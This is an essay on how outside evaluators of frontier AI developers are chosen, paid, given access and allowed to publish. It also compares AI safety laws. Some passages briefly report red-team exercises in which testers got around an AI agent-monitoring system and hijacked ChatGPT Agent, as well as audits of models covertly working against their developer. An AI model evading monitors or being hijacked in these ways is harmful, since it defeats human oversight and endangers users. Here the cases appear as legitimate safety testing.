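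Developers are right to ask how secure evaluators are. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models earlier in the year and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident. But an evaluator with employee-like access to a frontier developer is an attractive target, so the contract should require the evaluator to have security that matches its level of access.

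### The right to publish

A developer can demand the right to approve the whole report, to approve certain material, or only to remove specified kinds of information. At least one contract, seen by Reuters, bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract defines test results as confidential, the developer can veto publication of the findings.

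In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed, and a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

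By then more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter in which evaluators listed their minimum conditions, including control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. The letter probably strengthened the evaluators' position, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it changed the terms.

Even without a veto, a developer can redact the evidence readers most need. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a warning from METR's November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been redacted. Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. Readers still have the conclusions of the evaluator with the best access anyone has had, but they cannot check an important part of the argument for them.

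METR has two good practices for handling redactions. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and commented on the redactions in the public version (METR, 2026). It also attaches a short statement about redactions to its own reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can tell from such a statement whether the public evidence is enough to support the verdict.

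That report also shows how an evaluator can assess several rivals at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an assessment of AI agents used inside the companies, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary, METR's public report included non-public material that the companies had approved. The companies saw a draft about a week before publication but had no right to approve the final text. If this is accurate, each company controlled its own evidence but not the report's conclusions. Joint participation also makes it easier for a company to be candid, because it has less to fear from an unflattering report when its three main rivals are in it too.

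Evaluators have a reason to hold back even when their contract lets them speak. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access and free use of their models. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their decisions. Agreements with a fixed term of several years, or a rule requiring developers to give public reasons for ending an agreement, would reduce this pressure.

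### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole company rather than mainly a particular system.

- **AAL-1** was the peak of practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
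- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** takes these requirements further, with fewer assumptions and more of the company's systems and processes under examination.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any material deception by the company.

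Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They call for research to make both levels possible at reasonable cost, and for early trials at the leading companies.

Ruling out deception is hard because an auditor would have to establish that the model under test was the one the company actually used, that nobody had deleted records beforehand, and that no other model was running in a data centre the auditor had not seen. The company's own logs cannot prove any of this if the company can alter them, so the auditor would need a way to check computing hardware and records without depending on the developer's cooperation. There are also too few auditors, and an audit of an entire company would need many. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges.

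By these descriptions, METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to AAL-2, because METR can look for evidence itself and examine the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's pilots offer some very deep access but don't cover the company as a whole. The evaluators could not rule out a determined attempt to deceive them in either case.

### The arrangements of late 2026

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. OpenAI has a separate agreement with each of its four evaluators. A dash marks a term that the public accounts don't specify.

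| Evaluator | Team and duration | Scope | What the developer may keep out | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (third level) | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | May dispute redactions publicly without revealing the content |
| Anthropic's second level | – | More information than at the first level | Specified redactions, but no approval of the report | May challenge redactions publicly |
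| SecureBio at Anthropic (first level) | – | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic has to approve publication | – |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because it is unfavourable | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
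| METR at OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Everything about models in internal use only, and other non-public information on request | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Analysis of models' inner workings to monitor and correct training | – | – |

OpenAI told Reuters in October that its evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Under Apollo's more detailed terms, which thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A conversation may be the only evidence of something like a cancelled test, so readers of Apollo's two planned reports should look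 for refused attestations as well as findings.

Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an evaluation. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though some results will be published. The work may make the models safer, but it will give the public much less assurance than Apollo's reports.

#### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

In September Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Critics say the November agreements give them much less. Evaluators may talk only to approved staff and cannot read the company's internal messages, and in many cases OpenAI approves their team members. thezvi adds that none of the four agreements covers checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is one of an outside evaluator's main jobs.

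Some of the sharpest criticism of OpenAI comes from people in dispute with it. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued the company. Mikita Balesni is one of three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had recently been fired and had been closely involved in the Hugging Face inquiry. Thezvi reports that the ostensible reason for the firings was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. In his last week at OpenAI, Balesni saw evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made his promise. The firings, whether or not justified, may make other employees more cautious with evaluators.

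OpenAI says the agreements give evaluators "deep access" to models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and describes them as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying this access gives evaluators the evidence to find failures the company had not anticipated. OpenAI also notes that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect releases.

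The critics are right about the pledge. An employee can normally talk to any colleague, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. The agreements may still produce valuable evidence, because records of a model's reasoning and rewards during training are high on the access ladder and no outsider could get them from a public product. The danger is that OpenAI or its customers will treat four narrow studies as an endorsement of the whole company. The planned follow-up with Transluce will be a good test of OpenAI's intentions, because it covers the connection between tests and release decisions.

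### What outsiders have found that developers had not

Short outside projects have repeatedly found problems that large developers with their own security teams had missed. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff tried to get around part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood also found new weaknesses. These results are a strong argument for outside testing, and they also suggest that three weeks was not enough to find every flaw.

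Government institutes can contribute expertise that a developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) considers outside assessment particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its team found two new security flaws but at first thought attackers could not exploit them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and that the attack succeeded about half the time. A team that knew only conventional security or only AI might have concluded that the flaws could not be exploited. Early access had also helped the team understand how the product worked before it tested the released version.

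These institutes' access to models depends on politics as well as on the companies. The US government had blocked American developers from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. While such a block is in place, a developer cannot give early access to one of its most experienced testers, even if it wants to.

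Rival developers can also be useful testers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI called it the first joint evaluation of its kind. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models followed the order of priority among instructions well but did less well against jailbreaks. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of questions when unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more but made up more facts.

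Each company could have run most of these tests on its own models if it had thought of them. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such evaluations. But the exercise covered only public models, and both companies had released newer ones by the time the results came out. Neither company saw the other's training records or decisions.

Commercial rivalry soon complicated the arrangement. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the release of GPT-5, while OpenAI called its use of the models standard industry practice. Anthropic would still allow access for evaluation and safety work, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει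 την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. That exception is worth including in any future agreement between rivals, because tests that reveal a competitor's safety problems can also reveal how good its product is.

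## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

OpenAI and Anthropic chose each other as testers in 2025, and in 2026 each chose the outside organisations that would work in its offices. A developer that selects its evaluator can pick a lenient one. If the developer also pays the evaluator, or can decline to invite it back, the evaluator may lose future work by writing a critical report. Deeper access does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because the evaluator then has more to lose.

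### How a developer can influence an honest evaluator

A developer can get a favourable report without anyone lying. Suppose three honest evaluators would each independently miss a certain dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If the developer consults all three in private and publishes only the most favourable report, there is a 49% chance that the published report misses the flaw (1 − 0.8³). Competition makes this kind of selection more tempting, because a developer with a demanding evaluator can look less safe than a rival with a lenient one, even if their models are equally dangerous.

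An evaluator that accepts no money still needs the developer's permission to do its work. Suppose it hopes to do five more assessments at a company, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing all five from 10% to 40%. The report would then reduce the expected number of future assessments by 1.5. People who care about safety may feel this pressure more than people who care about money, because they can tell themselves, perhaps correctly, that softening a report now will let them prevent an accident later. METR and Redwood Research admitted to this kind of concern when explaining how they drafted their report on the Hugging Face attack.

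### Evidence from environmental audits

The best evidence that these incentives change what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly placed 233 of the plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules worked like this:

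1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

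The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The average effect is modest, but it shows that truthful reports can change a company's behavior as well as inform the public.

Although the engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings, an auditor who falsified ten had an 89% chance that they would repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But all the plants in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

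#### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be easy to copy, since a fund can pay an AI evaluator just as it paid Gujarat's auditors. Random assignment is harder because it needs several organisations able to do the same job, and very few can assess whether a frontier model might work against its developer. The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, whereas an AI developer can refuse to admit an assigned evaluator it dislikes.

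The most important difference is that pollution is easy to measure again. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading and compare it with a numerical limit. A second team checking Apollo Research's conclusions about OpenAI's models would need months, similar access and the same versions of the models. It might also reach a different conclusion in good faith, because much of the work is judgement.

A second team could still check part of an evaluator's work by rerunning the automated tests on a saved copy of the model or reading a random sample of the transcripts. Someone could also plant a known fault in a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. These checks would expose careless or invented results, but they would be much less useful for telling whether an evaluator had interpreted real results too kindly.

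The plants had another reason to cut pollution, because the regulator that received the reports could punish them. An AI developer that gets a bad report under a voluntary agreement may face only embarrassment.

### Shopping for credit ratings

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays a rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. Investors paid for ratings until Moody's began charging the companies in 1970 and its rival S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged the companies, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

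This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the payment rules at random. It is still persuasive, because Moody's rating of the same bond is a good comparison. It also concerns expert judgement about a future risk, which is closer to an AI evaluation than measuring emissions from a chimney is.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage-backed securities could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. Adding agencies does not necessarily help. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. The same risk applies to AI policy, where nearly everyone wants more evaluators. If developers continue to choose their own evaluators, a larger pool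 also gives them more chances to find a lenient one.

When borrowers default, everyone can see which agency had rated them highly, so bond ratings are at least tested eventually. A lenient AI evaluator might never be found out if the danger it missed is rare, and if the danger is a catastrophe, the evaluator would be found out too late to prevent it.

### Five ways to pay for evaluations

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Each possible funding source puts its own pressures on them.

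| Who pays | Example | Main advantage | What could still influence the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | Enough money for large teams | Fear of losing the contract or other business |
| Independent donors | METR | The developer cannot cut off the money | Donors' interests, and the need for access |
| Developers' employees | Transluce, in part | Donors who understand the work | Donors' wealth depends on a developer's success |
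| Government | UK AI Security Institute | No commercial interest in the result | Political priorities and budget cuts |
| A pooled levy on developers | None among the evaluators discussed here | No single company can drop its evaluator | Pressure from large contributors on whoever runs the fund |

#### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is in charge of the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long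 term.

Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year. METR's new commitments total about $71 million, roughly a third of that, so developer money could pay for more evaluation than donors have funded.

But Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty's evaluators reported a serious fault in Claude, they could reduce their colleagues' sales elsewhere in the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this relationship with the evaluators' public letter, which opposes evaluators having other significant business with the developer.

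Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI the same month, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers. These ties give Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but more reason to find both companies' models fit to sell.

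Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year, and Congress then barred auditors of public companies from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Faculty's work may still be excellent, but readers could judge it more easily if Accenture published what it earns from each developer for evaluations and for other services, and if the evaluators' pay and promotion did not depend on the sales side.

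#### Donors and developers' employees

METR planned to fund its embedded work at Anthropic itself. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator that the developer doesn't pay can still give the developer some influence over the text. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final version.

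Transluce discloses its connections in more detail. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees and 32% from that of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and has carried out no paid evaluations, although its policy would allow them. OpenAI covers the computing costs of Transluce's pilot there but pays no fee.

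Those percentages count only people who worked for a developer when they gave the money. They exclude anyone who had left a month earlier with valuable shares, so more than 38% of Transluce's revenue may depend on the fortunes of AI companies. Transluce also got over five times as much from Anthropic's staff as from OpenAI's in the year before it agreed to assess OpenAI, which is a reason to ask whether it might be too hard on OpenAI as well as too soft.

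Transluce has sensible protections. It refuses money that comes with editorial control, owns no shares in developers and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating its systems. It also promises that when it publishes findings about a developer, it will disclose funding from that developer's competitors and their employees. A limit on the share of its revenue that can come from any one company's staff would strengthen these rules, because disclosure doesn't make the money easier to replace.

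#### Government money and a levy

A government institute does not need a developer's money, and it can draw on classified expertise. But the government that runs it may want good relations with the industry, or may change its mind about AI safety after an election. The UK institute lost early access to American models for a time because of a decision in Washington, which no way of funding the institute could have prevented.

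Under a levy, every developer would pay into a fund spent by an independent body. If the developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year. A voluntary fund would be less secure, since a company could leave after a bad report, and each would prefer its rivals to pay. The independent body should also choose the evaluator, because developers who controlled how the pooled money was spent could still choose a lenient one.

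Industry has paid jointly for inspections before. A proposal in Tech Policy Press for funding AI assessments is modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, and calls on governments and companies to set up similar institutions before the first disaster. The TÜVs began in the 19th century, when owners of steam boilers formed associations to inspect their boilers. The owners had a strong interest in honest inspections because a faulty boiler could blow up their own factories. Much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people other than its developer, so AI developers probably need more outside pressure than boiler owners did.

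### The evaluators' conditions and their critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published its open letter on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

- Independence: no frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it or makes its pay depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
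- Variety: each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Openness: evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, subject to a redaction process with narrow grounds and a time limit, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Protection: developers do not retaliate, and evaluators have funding they can count on after an unflattering report.
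- Access: evaluators get what senior employees would have for a comparable risk assessment, including private conversations with staff.

The letter does not forbid developers from paying their evaluators, so Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture could meet its conditions. The joint business group almost certainly does not meet them. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from the access they demand, but the letter's conflict-of-interest conditions would also restrict them.

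The Forum's standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, turns some of these principles into a checklist. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation, and be free of organisational or financial control by the company under evaluation. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used the standard.

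#### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members are independent at all. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had such ties to the groups that monitored them. He thinks it does not matter whether a particular donor has given away his shares or an employee has changed her mind, because the public has to trust the whole arrangement.

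In the second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1 using a hypothetical case. A founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

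Bak-Coleman's strongest objection is that the checklist covers only jobs staff hold with the developer or a direct competitor while they are evaluating it, not jobs they recently left or are about to accept. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR had disclosed more than the checklist required.

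He also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a rival of the developer from controlling the evaluator. His example is Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but readers of its findings should know about its relationships with both companies.

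Other objections concern evaluators' relatives and colleagues, donors who may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the influence of wanting future access. The last is the hardest to fix with a disclosure rule, because every evaluator that wants access again has this conflict.

People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which he then criticized in his second. The Forum had already conceded in its letter that its list of conditions was incomplete and that making embedded evaluators effective would take far more work. OpenAI seems to have addressed part of the timing problem, since the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

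Bak-Coleman is right about recent employment and job offers, and adding a question about them to the checklist would fix much of the problem. His wider criticism is harder to act on. Many of the people who can find faults in a frontier model learned to do so at a company that builds such models, so a ban on former employees would exclude much of the expertise. It would be more practical to bar evaluators from assessing a recent employer and let people without those ties re-check the most important findings.

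### The October talks over publication

Four days after the Forum's letter, OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable if publishing a flaw would help attackers, but it needs a deadline. Otherwise, the developer could postpone an unwelcome finding until it no longer mattered.

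In the talks that followed, the developers sought more control over publication than their chief executives' promises allowed. Anthropic's position then shifted in early October. Reuters quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings as saying that the two sides argue because information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. A general promise of editorial independence does not settle who decides in such a case.

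Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. This review could correct beginners' mistakes, but it gives evaluators the least freedom to publish when they most want to be invited back and when readers have no record by which to judge them. Anthropic could get most of the same benefit by checking facts and publishing its disagreements, without the power to block a report.

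Developers also influence who does the evaluation. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are good reasons to reject someone, but the same power could be used to keep out a known critic. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI declined. It would also be useful to publish how many team members OpenAI rejected and the grounds for each rejection.

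### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI accused them of mishandling confidential information, including passing material to an outside safety organisation. The Journal did not say the dismissals were connected to the investigation.

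OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives in full. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

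The researchers deny mishandling information outside established procedures, leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. Their open letter says Korbak believed he was following company policy when he talked to the evaluators to build trust. It says Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang, whose case is different, wrote that OpenAI had told her she was fired for accessing an executive's inbox. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and IT had not acted on her request to remove it. She said she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately.

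Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers' letter is their own defence. The answer may also differ among the three cases. According to CNBC, Balesni and Korbak have said they believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators. Balesni also wrote on X that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, OpenAI could ease that fear by publishing what staff may tell an embedded evaluator without asking first, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

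### Questions to ask about an evaluator

- Who chose the evaluator, and did the developer consult others whose conclusions it has not published?
- How much of the evaluator's income comes from the developer, its rivals, their employees or people who hold their shares?
- Does any part of the evaluator's organisation sell other services to the developer, or sell the developer's products?
- Have the people who did the work recently been employed by the developer or a rival, or are they discussing a job there?
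- Could the developer end the arrangement after a critical report without giving public reasons?
- Has this evaluator ever published a finding that cost a developer something, and did the developer invite it back?
- Could someone else repeat the most important part of the work, and has anyone done so?

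## What laws and voluntary agreements require

OpenAI and Anthropic give outside evaluators access under voluntary agreements, and either company could stop doing so. A law can make outside checks mandatory, but so far Illinois's is the only American law on frontier AI that does, and its requirement doesn't start until 2028. The laws of California and New York require a developer to describe how it tests for catastrophic risk and to do what it has described.

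### The rules compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds, assesses models against them, applies protections and uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify any tests or require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they must report how far such evaluators were involved.

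The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

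New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party hired by the developer (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's House passed the bill 110 to 0. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments clarified who qualifies as an auditor and what an audit should include, partly to address Anthropic's concerns, and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

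The European Union's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It requires evaluations of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions, for example when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

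Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single test method. The Accord has had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with four evaluators to it, ITPro reports, though Sam Altman had already promised to give evaluators access before he signed.

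Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan are among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill that would set requirements that increase with the developer's size and replace differing state rules with uniform national standards.

| Regime | Who is covered | What must be tested | Outside check, and who picks the outsider | What is published | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
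|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of models with systemic risk in the EU | Systemic risks, with state-of-the-art methods | Only in the Code, with exceptions; the developer picks | Summaries where necessary; full reports go to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own methods | None | Framework, and a summary of results by the release date | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
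| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | As in California | None | Framework and reports on models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | As in California | Yearly audit; the developer picks | Framework and safety practices | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Most duties from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
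| White House Accord | Six signatories | Capabilities and alignment, by the company's own methods | Yes; the company picks | No publication duty in the four commitments | None | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Catastrophic risk, by the verifier's methods | Yes, by a verifier with a government licence | Reports on models, and safety incidents | A verifier can lose its licence | Bill, still under debate in mid-November |

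California's legislature also considered two bills on auditors. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with a state agency. Neither bill would have required developers to undergo an audit, and neither became law in 2025. The legislative session closed on 31 August 2026, and either bill would have to be reintroduced if it had not passed by then.

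### Publishing a framework, following it and being audited

xAI's release of Grok 4 in 2025, before any of these American laws took effect, shows how much depends on the kind of duty. The model came without the test results that xAI's framework had promised, and its cyber scores were above thresholds that xAI had dropped between the draft framework and the final one.

A duty to publish a framework would have revealed very little, because xAI had already published one. Readers could at least compare the two versions and see that xAI had removed the thresholds. SB 53 now makes this comparison easier by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

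If xAI had been legally required to follow its framework, the missing results would have been a violation, and a state lawyer could have established that by looking at xAI's website. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their results by the release date, whatever their frameworks say, so Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be a violation too. But most promises about testing concern things that outsiders cannot see, such as how many attempts the test team gave the model. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer complies with its own framework.

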